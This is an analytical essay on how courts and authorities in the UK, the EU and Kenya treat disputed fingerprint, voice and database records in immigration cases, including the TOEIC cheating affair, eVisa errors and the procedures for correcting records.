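In *YZ* (2011), the High Court went further than RZ. Three young Eritreans were resisting transfer to Italy, and two of them, MT and YM, denied having claimed asylum there. The judge held that Eurodac data that officials had checked was "conclusive" unless the person offered "substantiated and verifiable statements". That phrase came from an EU rule on a different question, whether the first country's responsibility had since ended, for example because the applicant had left the EU for three months. Applying it to whether someone had claimed asylum at all puts a truthful applicant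 in a difficult position, because it is hard to verify that a person did not do something.

The lawyers also argued that the court had to decide for itself whether the earlier asylum claim had happened, because the claim was a "precedent fact", meaning a fact that must be true before officials have any power to act. The judge disagreed because the transfer rules mainly regulate relations between governments. But in Alam, the Upper Tribunal treated alleged cheating in an English test as a precedent fact and heard witnesses under cross-examination, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Fact-finding TOEIC/ETS Judicial Review*. This meant that a student accused of cheating could get a fuller hearing than a child who denied having claimed asylum in Italy.

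The decision in *YZ* was probably right on its facts. Italy had accepted both young men on the basis that it had given them residence papers, and it knew MT under another name. But the Home Office took more than two months to answer MT's lawyers' request for the evidence. It also conceded that the form it gave people at fingerprinting did not mention their right to see and correct their data. People who are expected to produce verifiable statements need at least to know about that right.

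Two decisions published in 2023 show how the rule works when the state has prepared its case badly. In the first, the Upper Tribunal (2023) heard a young Iraqi Kurd who said he had first left home in June 2018. The Home Office relied on fingerprints taken in Austria in 2015 and in Greece in April 2018. It never disclosed the prints, so his expert had nothing to compare. His lawyers pointed out that he would have been 13 or 14 in 2015, and Eurodac didn't then include the prints of children under 14. The judge held that the lower tribunal had failed to make the Home Office prove its case, and ordered a new hearing.

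The second case, which the Upper Tribunal (2023) decided in September, had the opposite outcome. A Hazara man said he was Afghan, but the Home Office thought he was from Pakistan because of what somebody with matching fingerprints had told the Finnish authorities. A judge gave the match no weight, as there was no name, birth date or photograph from Finland. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision, mainly because the judge had relied on the man's Afghan identity document without properly considering whether its contents could be trusted. The judge had also erred by ignoring what the tribunal called the "RZ presumption", although the tribunal acknowledged that the presumption might not apply, since nothing showed that a British examiner had confirmed the match.

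It also made clear that fingerprints could prove that the man had been in Finland but not what he said there. The Home Office's only evidence of what he said was an email reporting that he claimed to be an Afghan citizen born in Pakistan. The judge could properly have given this email little weight. An official who writes "Eurodac shows that he is Pakistani" is presenting information from an email as a biometric finding.

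### The English-test affair

British courts faced a much weaker kind of match after February 2014, when the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover film of cheating in an English test required for many visas. The test, TOEIC, belonged to the US organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS). Candidates stepped away from their computers while fluent speakers, known as proxies, took the speaking test for them. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) is the fullest account of what followed.

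ETS went back over the recordings of 66,471 speaking tests, most of them taken in the UK between 2011 and 2014. Software looked for the same voice in tests taken under different names and flagged 58,464 tests, or 88%. Two trained listeners in the US then checked each flagged test independently. They confirmed 58% of the software's results and had at least some doubt about the other 42%. ETS also moved some tests from one category to another to fit the pattern at the test centre. Its final verdicts on the British tests were as follows.

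| Verdict | Tests | Share | What the Home Office did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid (same voice under several names) | 33,663 | 58% | Cancelled or refused visas for cheating |
| Questionable (for example, a suspicious test centre) | 22,476 | 39% | Required a new test and an interview before extending a visa |
| Cleared | 2,222 | 4% | Accepted the result |

The listeners doubted more than two in five of the software's results, so they were clearly doing more than approving them. But nobody knew how often the listeners were right. ETS had never used voice recognition on this test, and it ran no pilot and had no control group of recordings from known speakers. The National Audit Office found that ETS's lists contained 462 more invalid tests than the listeners had confirmed. The evidence for those tests may have been the test centre's record more than the voice.

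The Home Office acted for two years without an expert opinion on the method. It had sent five civil servants to the US to see the process and listen to a few recordings, but none of them knew the technology. In 2015 an expert for the National Union of Students warned that the software could be wrong in up to 20% of cases and human listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's own expert estimated in 2016 that well under 1% of the people accused were innocent. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on another ETS test and reasoned that the listeners would have removed most of those errors. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and neither had heard many recordings.

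Cheating certainly took place on a large scale. Courts had convicted 25 people by 2019, and the marks in the invalid tests were far too high for an ordinary group of candidates, with 92% at the level of a fluent speaker. The auditors also found results that were harder to explain. In 100 invalid speaking tests, the supposed proxy had scored too low for a student visa, although candidates would have had little reason to pay a substitute who spoke poor English. ETS had also listed about 6,000 people as UK nationals, but the Home Office could not confirm that any of them were British.

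By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, though some may have left for other reasons. The authorities had removed about 2,500 by force. Around 12,500 appeals had reached a first hearing, and the appellants had won 3,714, or about 40% of those with a clear winner. Many won on grounds such as family life, so the 40% is not a measure of how many were innocent. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17% of those the person had been proved innocent of cheating, and in another 57% cheating was not proven.

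ETS at first refused to release recordings, and it told one student that it had destroyed the data after two years. Some students who did get a recording heard a stranger's voice. A proxy might have taken the test, or somebody might have filed the wrong recording under the student's name, and the student couldn't show which. Another student had bank records placing him in London on the day the Home Office said he took the test in Leicester. Officials replied that he could still have used a proxy.

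### Two tribunals and the same voices

In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal considered the cases of two men whom ETS had identified as cheats. It held that the Home Office had met its evidential burden, so the men had a case to answer. After they answered it, the Home Office failed to prove dishonesty, partly because of what the headnote calls "multiple frailties" in its general evidence. Its main witnesses were not experts in voice recognition, and ETS gave no evidence.

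The National Audit Office misread this result when it wrote that the courts had accepted that the evidence "places the burden of proof on individuals". The tribunal had decided only that the individuals needed to respond. A student who reads that she has to prove her innocence may give up, although in law she wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

A parliamentary group called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe" in July 2019, according to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022). But the Home Office had more evidence by March 2022, including the records of criminal trials, and in *DK & RK* the tribunal's president and vice-president found the evidence "amply sufficient" to require an answer. They thought the rate of false accusations might be 1%, or possibly 3%, and saw no proper basis for a higher figure.

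The judges may have mixed up the two experts. Their ruling attributes the 1% to Philip Harrison and the possible 3% to Peter French. But Bindmans' *TOEIC Common Documents*, a bundle from a law firm that represented students, lists Harrison as the students' union's expert, and the auditors attribute the low estimate to the Home Office's expert. If the judges swapped the names, they attributed to the students' own expert an optimistic view that he had not expressed in 2015.

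The tribunal reasoned mostly from context. The evidence of fraud was overwhelming, even though an accusation that an approved college helped its students to cheat would normally be hard to believe. ETS had cancelled every result at New London College, where RK had taken her test. In DK's session at another centre, 20 of the 27 candidates had used a proxy, according to the Home Office. The tribunal therefore had to decide whether RK and DK were each among the many candidates who had certainly cheated.

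The appellants argued that somebody could have attached the wrong recording to a name. Peter Sommer, an expert on digital evidence, pointed out that the files had lost their original time and place data when ETS converted them. The tribunal replied that he had shown only that errors were possible and had not found one. It added that a fraudulent centre would make sure its customers got the marks they had paid for. That argument is persuasive about customers, but it doesn't apply to a candidate who had not paid to cheat. Sommer also suggested that a centre might swap in better answers to improve its own results.

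The ruling shows that a candidate could end up with a proxy against her will. Bernita Basnet, who spoke good English and had paid her solicitor a substantial fee, went to New London College in May 2013 to take the test. A woman sat down beside her and insisted on doing it for her, despite her protests. A voice comparison would have correctly found a proxy in that test, but whether a candidate in her position was dishonest would depend on what she then did with the certificate.

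DK and RK were not strong witnesses. Both obtained their recordings, and neither claimed to recognise their own voice. RK said that she had never taken the June 2012 test whose result supplemented her visa application, and couldn't explain who else would have known that her first score was too low. The Home Office also pointed to DK's memory of ten or twelve people in the room. That is much weaker evidence, because he was recalling a test from eight years earlier.

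According to Parallel Parliament, the Home Office told Parliament that it saw no need for a major change of approach. It added the tribunal's conclusions to its *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions*. In a later Upper Tribunal appeal, the department overstated those conclusions, and its representative accepted that the written grounds had mischaracterised the ruling on what follows when a recording doesn't match the appellant's voice.

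### When a denial is all there is

An invented example shows how the tribunal could be right about the evidence in general while innocent people still lost. Suppose 29,000 candidates took the test honestly and the voice check wrongly accuses 1% of them, or 290 people. Suppose also that the check catches every cheat and that a tenth of the cheats deny it.

| | Cheating is common | Cheating is rare |
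|---|---|---|
| Honest candidates | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| Cheats, all caught | 29,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest candidates accused, who all deny it | 290 | 290 |
| Cheats who deny it | 2,900 | 100 |
| Share of denials that are true | 9% | 74% |

A judge whose only evidence is the match and a denial should believe the denial where cheating is rare and reject it where cheating is common. In the second case, each rejection has a 91% chance of being correct, but the judge will also reject all 290 true denials. At an error rate of 3%, there would be 870 true denials, about 23% of all denials, and the judge would still reject them all.

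The balance of probabilities does not protect honest candidates here, because it leads to the same result in every one of these cases. Only evidence that distinguishes them from the cheats can clear them. They might have such evidence if they could compare the original recording with their own voice, or see the log of their test session. ETS held most of this material and had no legal duty to prove anything.

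A tribunal can also rely on context that is too broad, such as a national figure for cheating. The share of cheats differed between test centres and probably between sessions at the same centre, so a national figure understates the case against someone tested at a college where cheating was routine and overstates it against someone tested where it was rare.

### A missing exit from the Schengen area

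Under EU border law, a gap in a database can shift the burden of proof. Most visitors from outside the EU may spend up to 90 days in any 180-day period in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. The Entry/Exit System, which started on 12 October 2025, records their faces, fingerprints and border crossings, and counts the days they stay.

The Schengen Borders Code allows officials to presume that a visitor is not, or is no longer, entitled to be in the Schengen area if the visitor is there but the system has no file on them, or if their permitted stay has run out and the system shows no exit. The visitor can rebut the presumption with any credible evidence, such as a plane ticket or proof of having been elsewhere. If they succeed, officials have to correct the record; otherwise, the authorities may begin to send them back. People can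 also avoid the presumption by showing that they have a residence permit, a long-stay visa or EU free-movement rights.

There is a reasonable case for this rule. Travellers usually know when they left and often have a ticket, a card payment or a stamp from the next country, while officials can't check every country for evidence that they were there. The rule also requires only credible evidence, a lower standard than the "cogent" evidence required in RZ. The rule works less well for someone who crossed by car two years ago and paid in cash.

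Gaps in the records were likely in the first year. Countries had to register only about a tenth of crossings at first and about a third from January 2026, so the system could easily contain a traveller's entry but not their exit. Portugal suspended the system at Lisbon airport for three months from the end of December because of the queues. Guards continued to stamp passports during the rollout, which gave travellers a second record, but the system was due to replace the stamps on 10 April 2026. A visitor whose exit goes unrecorded after that date no longer has the simplest way to prove they left.

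Even a small failure rate could wrongly flag many travellers. If ten million visitors leave on time and the system misses 0.5% of their exits, it will show 50,000 false overstays. If another 150,000 people really do overstay, a quarter of the apparent overstayers will in fact have left on time. A fair rule would not apply the presumption to any crossing point and date on which the system was down or the guards had suspended it. The authorities, unlike the traveller, have records of when this happened.

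### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts had a similar problem with accounting software. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement because it was burdensome and, for most records, pointless. Courts returned to presuming that machines work properly unless there is evidence that they don't. Strictly, the defendant has only an evidential burden, so once there is some evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the machine was reliable.

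The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches after its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. Many could offer only their word that they hadn't taken it. The Post Office and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, had information about bugs that could have caused the shortfalls, but the defendants did not. In 2019 the High Court found that such bugs existed. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose the problems, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by law.

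In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested that any change should exclude everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs. It is hard to write a rule that would have exposed the faults in Horizon but would not require an engineer in every speed camera case. One option is to keep the presumption for simple devices but require anyone who relies on a complex system to disclose its known faults and error logs.

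In the Horizon cases, the Post Office often had no sign of theft except the software's figures, while in the immigration cases the Home Office had film, spreadsheets and confessions of fraud at the test centres. But the reasoning in *DK & RK*, that nobody had found an actual error, has the same weakness as the presumption about computers. A lack of known errors is good evidence of reliability only if outsiders have had a proper chance to look for them. The auditors found that even the Home Office lacked the access to check ETS's assessments.

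### How much a confirmed match should count

There is a strong case for treating a confirmed fingerprint match as nearly conclusive. Ten fingerprints are very good evidence, and the examiner's check is separate from the software's. Most people who dispute a match are wrong, as the man in RZ was, according to his own expert. If a denial were enough to defeat a match, everyone facing a transfer would have a reason to deny it, and judges would have to guess from people's manner who was lying. That would probably cause more mistakes than fingerprint matching does, and the mistakes would be less consistent.

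However, a wrongly matched person usually has to prove a negative, and the state holds most of the evidence that could help. The examiner often works for the same ministry that wants the person to leave. A strong presumption that the match is correct also gives officials less reason to prepare their case. Fifteen years after RZ, the Home Office still came to one hearing without the prints and to another without evidence that anyone had checked them.

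There are other options besides these two positions. The hypothetical asylum office had 490 disputed matches, of which 15 were false. Suppose that three of the 15 people wrongly matched can prove they were somewhere else, and that an independent examiner would expose 13 of the errors. Suppose also that the state can't produce the original prints in 5% of cases, and that it has a photograph or other supporting evidence for 80% of the correct matches but none of the false ones.

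| Rule | Wrongly matched people who lose, out of 15 | Correct matches the state can't prove, out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| The match stands unless the person disproves it | 12 | 0 |
| The match stands only if the state supplies both sets of prints and an independent examiner agrees | 2 at most | About 24 |
| The state must always add a different kind of evidence | 0 | 95 |

The second rule loses very few correct matches and protects most of the people whom the first would fail to protect. It keeps the presumption in RZ, but the state must justify relying on it. The third rule protects everyone in this example but loses one correct match in five, and a real photograph would sometimes seem to support a false match. It makes more sense where no independent examiner is available or where the prints are poor.

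The second rule would also have to apply to each fact separately. A confirmed match would establish that two sets of prints came from the same person. The recorded date and place would count as reliable until the person gave a specific reason to doubt them, such as having been too young to be registered in Eurodac at the time. The state would then have to check with the country that made the entry. Nothing would be presumed about what the person said abroad, and the state would need the interview record to prove it.

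Courts should be slower to extend the presumption to faces and voices. A resemblance that causes the software to produce a false face match may also mislead the examiner who checks it, and no one had tested the listeners in the English-test affair on similar recordings of known speakers. In such cases, a match could still meet the evidential burden and require the person to respond. To meet the burden of proof, the state would also need evidence about that particular person, such as a payment to a proxy or their name on a test centre's list of substitutes.

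Cases are harder to decide when the original sample no longer exists, because no examiner can repeat the comparison. ETS told one student that their test data no longer existed. If the state or its contractor destroyed the sample after learning of the dispute, a court could reasonably refuse to rely on the match. If the sample was deleted earlier under an ordinary deletion rule, nobody did anything wrong, but its absence should still count against the side that had the burden of proof and chose how long to keep its evidence.

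## Correcting the record and every copy of it

A judgment that a match was wrong doesn't change the record that produced the match. A German judge can stop a transfer to Italy, but only the Italian authorities can edit the Italian entry in Eurodac. Until they do, the next official who searches the database will see the same data and may make the same decision.

Officials elsewhere may also have copied the error. If Sweden has taken a wrong birth date from another country's file and printed it in a refugee's travel document, correcting the file won't correct the document. A false match can recur even if nobody has copied anything, because the two sets of fingerprints haven't changed and the same software will give them the same score. The duty to report false Eurodac matches to eu-LISA doesn't require the agency to stop the two records from matching in future.

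### Correcting a Schengen alert or a Eurodac record

Suppose border guards in Madrid refuse entry to a Moroccan engineer because of a French alert in the Schengen Information System (SIS). France annulled its ban on him last year, but nobody deleted the alert. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1861 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), only France can delete the alert, and it should have done so when it annulled the ban.

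The engineer can still apply in Spain or any other Schengen country, according to *The Schengen Information System* (2023), a guide by the Coordinated Supervision Committee, through which data protection authorities supervise the database. The authority must reply within one month, or within three if it needs longer and explains why. Spain must first let France comment, and it can withhold information for reasons such as national security.

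If he shows Spanish officials the annulment, they have two working days to pass that evidence to France, which must check it and correct the alert "without delay". If the two countries still disagree two months after the evidence came to light, Spain must refer the dispute to the data protection authorities, which have no fixed deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1862 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets the same two deadlines for police alerts.

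The Eurodac procedure is similar but gives the person less help when countries disagree.

| | Schengen alert | Eurodac record |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The country that issued it | The country that entered it |
| Reply to the person | One month, or up to three | The same, under general data protection law |
| Another country finds evidence of an error | It must report it within two working days | It must report it "as soon as possible" |
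| The countries disagree | Data protection authorities decide, after two months | The country that entered the data explains its refusal in writing |
| Where the person can sue | Any member state | The country that entered the data |

An asylum seeker in Germany may therefore have to bring a case in Italy over an Italian entry. The engineer could sue in Spain, and France would have to enforce the final ruling. A Eurodac request must also include the person's biometric data, which the authority must erase after dealing with the request. The application can be simple, as in Norway, where the immigration directorate (UDI) provides a form on its page *Right to correct or delete personal data in Eurodac Recast*.

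While an authority checks a disputed entry, the person can ask it to restrict use of the data. This right could prevent a transfer based on a wrong birth date. However, general data protection law allows exceptions for important public interests, and a government may argue that border control is one.

Authorities can also obstruct a correction by demanding proof the person can't get, as happened to the woman in Sweden who had no Syrian passport. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited such demands in *Deldits* (2025). Hungary had given refugee status to a transgender man from Iran but entered him in its asylum register as female. It refused to correct the entry without proof of surgery. The court held that an authority can ask for evidence reasonably needed to show the error, but can't require proof of surgery. The same reasoning might help a refugee who has to produce a passport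 from the state they fled, though the court didn't decide that point.

### What happens to old alerts and copies

SIS has safeguards against forgotten alerts. When the national office that handles SIS enquiries sees that an alert has served its purpose, it notifies the authority that created the alert. That authority has 15 days to explain why it wants to keep the alert. If it doesn't reply, the office must make sure the alert is deleted. Bans also expire automatically after a review period of three years, or five for some longer bans, unless the issuing country extends them.

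Other copies can last longer. Spain generally can't copy the French alert into its own files, but if it has acted on the alert, it can keep a record of it for three years, or longer if Spanish law allows. The national offices can keep their correspondence for up to a year after the alert is deleted. A Spanish official could therefore find a record of the refusal at Madrid airport after France has deleted the alert, without seeing that France had annulled the ban.

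When one country adds a protection mark to a Eurodac record, or erases the record because the person has become a citizen, Eurodac notifies the other countries with linked records within 72 hours. The European Union regulation does not require this 72-hour notice for an ordinary correction, such as a corrected birth date. But general data protection law requires an authority to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the wrong data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

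Deleting an alert may be the wrong remedy for someone whose identity has been misused, because the police may still be looking for the impostor. SIS allows the country that issued the alert to add the innocent person's details to it, including fingerprints and a photograph, so that officers can tell the two apart. The victim must consent to having their biometrics put into a police database and can withdraw that consent later.

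### Rosina Davis at Heathrow

The UK keeps its own border warnings in a Home Office database called the Warnings Index. Solicitors Journal's *Rosina Davis v SSHD* (2026) covers the case of a Ghanaian citizen who had permission to live in the UK as the main carer of a British child. When Davis returned to Heathrow from a holiday in Spain on 20 August 2023, a "STOP" marker led officers to move her from the passport desk to a waiting area, where they held her for 30 minutes.

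The marker dated from January 2023. The Home Office had given Davis permission to stay on family grounds and, three days later, refused a separate application under the post-Brexit residence scheme. The refusal didn't affect her permission, but it triggered the marker. Under the department's policy, staff should have removed the marker when she entered the country that March, but they failed to do so because of human error.

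Mr Justice Cavanagh held that the August detention would not have happened without this mistake. Davis was entitled to expect the Home Office to follow its policy, so the detention was unlawful and amounted to false imprisonment, the civil wrong of detaining someone without lawful authority, even briefly.

The judge nevertheless upheld the policy of using markers for people in her position. An earlier refusal can be a good reason to look more closely at a traveller, and officers at the passport desk can't see full immigration records. He considered a short detention to fill that gap in their information exactly what Parliament intended when it gave officers the power to detain.

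That reasoning distinguishes Davis's case from *MXK SXB v SSHD Final Judgment* (2023), in which the High Court condemned a practice of detaining travellers over unpaid National Health Service (NHS) bills. The debts had nothing to do with whether the travellers could enter the country. One mother recalled officers holding her and her baby for three or four hours in 2015, without food or anywhere to change a nappy. An officer told her this would happen at every entry until she settled the debt.

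The Davis ruling makes removing the marker very important, because the same half-hour stop would probably have been lawful if the marker had still been valid. A marker can prompt a useful check, but once an officer has confirmed that the traveller has permission, another stop for the same reason achieves nothing. The Home Office relied on staff to remove the marker, and it stayed because somebody forgot. If the marker had expired automatically after the next entry unless an officer gave a reason to keep it, the August stop would not have happened.

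Travellers can't easily spot such an error. The court held that the Home Office could keep its marker policy unpublished for national security reasons, so Davis had no way to know the rule that staff had broken. In Payne Hicks Beach's *Secret STOP marker policy and implications (Rosina Davis v SSHD)*, immigration lawyer Matt Ingham points to requests for personal data, disclosure before a lawsuit, and damages claims as ways to challenge unlawful stops. All three are more likely to help after a stop than to prevent the first one.

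Davis also won on equality law. The Home Office admitted that it had still not completed an assessment of how its power to stop and examine travellers affects different groups, more than three years after a court found the same failing in the NHS-debt case. She lost her human rights claims because the judge considered such a short stop at a border too minor to count as a deprivation of liberty. The court left the remedy to a later hearing.

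### Two people with a wrong eVisa

Davis could resume her journey after half an hour, but a wrong eVisa can affect someone's daily life for months. Since the end of 2024, this online record has been the only proof of immigration status for millions of people in the UK. Employers, landlords and banks rely on it. In March 2026 the High Court decided a case brought by two people who wanted the Home Office to provide a back-up.

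The first, known as BSC, is a refugee and a survivor of trafficking. Her eVisa displayed the name and birth date she was given when she was trafficked. According to her solicitors in Deighton Pierce Glynn's *Home Secretary facing legal action over eVisa system issues and linked policies*, this retraumatised her and put the benefits she lived on at risk. The second, Suarez, is a vulnerable adult whose eVisa wrongly stated that she could not claim public funds, so she had to live on the much more limited asylum support payments for months longer than necessary.

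The problems lasted six months for BSC and nine for Suarez, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system* (2026). The Home Office corrected their records only after the two claimants went to court, and until then it refused to give them any other proof of their status. A letter or a separate digital certificate would have let them prove it while staff traced the fault.

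The Home Office objects to a back-up mainly because a person's status can change. A printed document may still look valid after the person has lost the right to stay, or may omit a right they have since gained. Campaigners had proposed a QR code that people could save or print, but officials insisted in 2023 that every check must show the current status. In November 2025, in a related case about people waiting for a visa extension, the Court of Appeal accepted that only an online record can immediately prove someone's current status, according to the law reporter ICLR. The Home Office also points out that eVisas can't be lost or stolen and that most of the more than ten million holders have no trouble.

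In the Administrative Court case *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026), the claimants first argued that the Home Office had "fettered its discretion", meaning that it had adopted a rigid rule where the law required it to consider exceptions. Mr Justice Eyre disagreed. The regulations require the department to consider whether to issue an immigration document, but they let it choose between a physical and an electronic one, so it was allowed to choose electronic documents for everybody.

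The second argument was that having no back-up was irrational when errors were inevitable and caused hardship. The judge accepted that errors caused hardship, which can include losing access to work, housing, benefits and free health care. But irrationality is a hard test to meet. People could reasonably disagree about whether a back-up was needed, and the Home Office was taking other steps, including a 12-month plan to stabilise the system. The court therefore dismissed the claim.

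The ruling leaves the Home Office free to offer a back-up. It also contains evidence that the ordinary complaints process doesn't always work. The judge noted that staff had fixed some errors only when people threatened or began legal action, and had then done so fairly quickly. He thought this "cuts both ways", since it showed that the faults could be fixed. But a fix that depends on threatening legal action is of little help to someone without a lawyer.

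People can still ask a court to order a correction to their own eVisa. But if the Home Office fixes the record before the hearing, it can argue there is nothing left to decide, as the solicitor Unkha Banda explained in Computer Weekly's *Home Office digital-only eVisa system could be ruled unlawful*. This helps the individual, but the court may never examine why the error lasted so long.

### Kenyans registered as refugees

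In Kenya, tens of thousands of citizens have found that their fingerprints identify them correctly but lead to a record that lists them as foreigners. Most are ethnic Somalis from the dry north-east, where the Dadaab refugee camps opened in 1991. During droughts, some Kenyan families registered there as refugees to get food, medical care and schooling, and a few people did so hoping to be resettled abroad.

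In 2007 UNHCR began fingerprinting everyone in the camps, partly to stop people from collecting rations twice. It later shared its database with the Kenyan government, and the data were merged with the national database, according to JURIST's *Kenya high court affirms citizenship rights of Somali Kenyan nationals*. Children whose parents had registered them for food applied for national identity cards at 18 and learned that the government had them on file as refugees.

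Amina Saida was two when her parents took her to Dadaab. Okata (2026) reports in *Stateless at Home* that when she applied for a card in 2022, an official told her that her fingerprints were in the refugee database and that she was from Somalia. She showed him her parents' Kenyan identity cards, but it didn't help. Without a card, people like her can't open a bank account or get a driving licence, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), and they struggle to find formal work.

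The match was correct, but the official was wrong to treat Saida's registration as proof of nationality. As a Kenyan by birth, she had never stopped being a citizen.

These claims are hard for the government to check. A Somali refugee could gain a great deal by posing as a Kenyan whose parents had registered him to get food, and the database would hold the same kind of entry for both. Vetting committees, which began work in 2015 and again in 2019, therefore asked for documents and fingerprints from people who could vouch for the applicant. Campaigners objected that some committees wanted grandparents' identity cards and birth certificates, which many families don't have.

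Passing the vetting often changed little. The Standard describes a man whom officials had confirmed as Kenyan in 2016, along with about 19,000 others. UNHCR then stopped his refugee rations, but he still didn't get an identity card.

In 2021 three affected people and the rights group Haki na Sheria sued. One claimant, Sahal Abdi Amin, was eight when an uncle registered him at a camp. Since August 2020 he had held a letter clearing him as a Kenyan, but his name was still in the refugee database. The government argued that the claimants had caused their own problem by lying, and that false registration was a crime.

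In January 2025 the High Court of Kenya ruled mostly in their favour, holding in *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025) that people can't lose citizenship by birth because they, or their parents, registered as refugees out of desperation. Judge John Onyiego gave the authorities 60 days to take everyone who had passed the vetting off the refugee database and to issue identity documents to Amin and another claimant.

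For people still waiting to be vetted, he ordered the government to set up or revive the committees within 60 days and report to the court after six months. He would not declare them citizens without an individual check. That was a sensible limit, since a blanket order might have given Kenyan nationality to some actual refugees, but it left the people still waiting dependent on the same slow process.

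In April 2026, more than a year after the 60 days ran out, Kenya's refugee commissioner, Mercy Mwasaru, told Okata that officials had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and had 26,000 to go. At that average rate, about 2,000 a year, clearing the rest would take another 13 years. Mwasaru said the checks took time because security and intelligence staff had to guard against fraud.

The claimants had counted more than 19,000 cleared people in two counties, 14,762 of them in Garissa, so the official figure may cover Garissa alone or only people whose names have left the database. Even that isn't enough to get a card. Adan Gure told Okata that he was one of the 14,000. Officials had vetted him in 2020 and promised him a card within three months, but he was still waiting, as was Saida.

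### What a working correction includes

In Kenya, people had to satisfy a vetting committee, the refugee service and the office that issues identity cards, and success with one didn't guarantee success with the next. One named officer should be responsible for the whole correction until the person has a usable document. The officer would list every database involved, order the changes they have authority to make and set deadlines for others to reply. An intelligence service may have a real objection, but it should have to state by a fixed date that it has one, so that a case can't go unanswered for years.

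This takes staff. If each of the remaining 26,000 Kenyan cases took ten hours of an officer's time, 50 officers working 1,600 hours a year would need a little over three years to finish. The ten hours are a guess, but even if each case took twice as long, they would finish in about half the time it would take at the current pace.

The person also needs temporary proof of status while the officer works. This could be a certificate that lasts 28 days, with a code that an employer or landlord can check. Because the certificate would expire so soon, it would largely address the Home Office's concern about outdated documents. Suppose 10,000 people hold such certificates and 1% of them would lose their status within a year. Only about eight would lose it during the 28 days. Without the certificates, all 10,000 would be unable to prove a right that nearly all of them have.

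An authority can issue the certificate at once if its own decision letter confirms the person's status and only the display is wrong, as with Suarez. Issuing one is harder when the person's identity is disputed. Giving every Kenyan applicant a full identity card before vetting would defeat the purpose of vetting, but a temporary document could let applicants work and open a bank account. Either document is useful only if the law protects an employer or bank that accepts it in good faith.

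Once the officer has corrected the source record, everyone who received the wrong data should get a notice with the old entry, the new one and a request to review any decision based on the old one. eu-LISA's logs record which unit retrieved Eurodac data and when, but officials may use them only to monitor data protection and security. As part of that monitoring, a data protection authority could use the logs to check that no recipient was missed. Employers and landlords should get a notice only if the migrant consents, because it might reveal more about the migrant's immigration history than the error did.

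An EU country may be unable to get every copy corrected. It can pass Eurodac data to a country outside the EU to obtain travel papers for someone it wants to return. It can ask that country to correct its copy, but can't force it to.

The officer should then repeat the search that caused the problem. Looking up Davis in the Warnings Index in April 2023 would have shown the old marker four months before her detention. With an eVisa, an error can return after it is corrected, as it did with some merged identities, so the officer could check again after a week, after a month and before the person next travels. After a false match, the database should store a note that the two records belong to different people, like the green link in the EU's multiple-identity detector.

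Compensation covers the harm that a correction can't undo. Under the Eurodac and SIS rules, people can claim for financial loss and distress, and the country that holds the records is liable unless it proves that it was not responsible. In the UK, the terms of the eVisa account disclaim liability for losses, but Banda told Computer Weekly that people can still bring civil claims over lost work or benefits. The Kenyan claimants had not asked for damages, and the judge left each side to pay its own legal costs.

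Suing makes little sense for someone who has lost a few weeks' wages. A fixed payment for each week without proof would be simpler. At £100 a week, a figure used only for illustration, Suarez would have received about £3,900 for her nine months. The payment should run from the day the person reports the error, because a department could save money by admitting the mistake late if it paid only from the day of admission. Someone who had lost a job or a home would still need the right to sue for losses the payment didn't cover.

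## Measuring errors and testing the reviewers

The number of known errors is a minimum, because authorities don't find out about every error, and they can only correct or pay compensation for the ones they do. People who never learn that officials matched them to someone else's record won't complain. Others know but have no right of appeal, or the authorities remove them from the country before they can appeal. Errors in a person's favour also stay hidden, because an applicant whose earlier file the software missed has little reason to mention it.

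Staff can also notice errors but have no effective way to report them. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border watchlist platform with a system called Helios. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the old system in real time. In Helios only the owner of the source data could correct a record, and border staff had no dedicated way to reach the owner. They were told to leave personal information out of any report, which made it almost impossible to say whose record was wrong. In the first ten days they sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records.

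A temporary reporting system opened on 25 October 2025. By March 2026 staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents through it, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. A graph of reported errors would rise steeply from late 2025, although the records may have been just as bad the year before.

### How many eVisa errors there are

The Home Office introduced a web form for reporting eVisa errors on 12 December 2024 (Tapp, 2025, *Visas*, a parliamentary answer). It took outsiders more than a year to find out how many errors people were reporting. Lawyers made a freedom of information request in February 2025, which the Home Office refused because extracting the figures would cost too much. Malhotra (2025, *Visas*) gave Parliament a similar reason in June. The news outlet Politico also made a request that month, which the Home Office refused because it planned to publish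 the data later. In September, a minister confirmed in a letter to another peer that the department would publish figures despite the cost (Hanson, 2025, *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill*).

The Home Office then promised them for spring 2026. They came out on 1 July, according to the update log of UK Visas and Immigration's *Online immigration status (eVisa)* (2024).

By then, in the High Court case about online-only eVisas, a Home Office official had given evidence that the public submitted 116,011 eVisa enquiries from April to October 2025. Computer Weekly reported that 34,550 of them (30%) involved no error and the other 81,461 (70%) concerned errors that staff had to deal with. The Home Office argued in the same case that the claimants had overstated how common the problems were. Nobody outside the department could have tested that argument while it was refusing to release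 the figures.

The 81,461 errors in seven months average about 11,600 a month. If each affected a different person, about 0.8% of the roughly ten million eVisas had an error. Most holders therefore had no reported problem. EIN's *Border inspector commends implementation of eVisas and ETAs* reports that in September 2026 the borders inspector praised the introduction of eVisas but warned that more work was needed.

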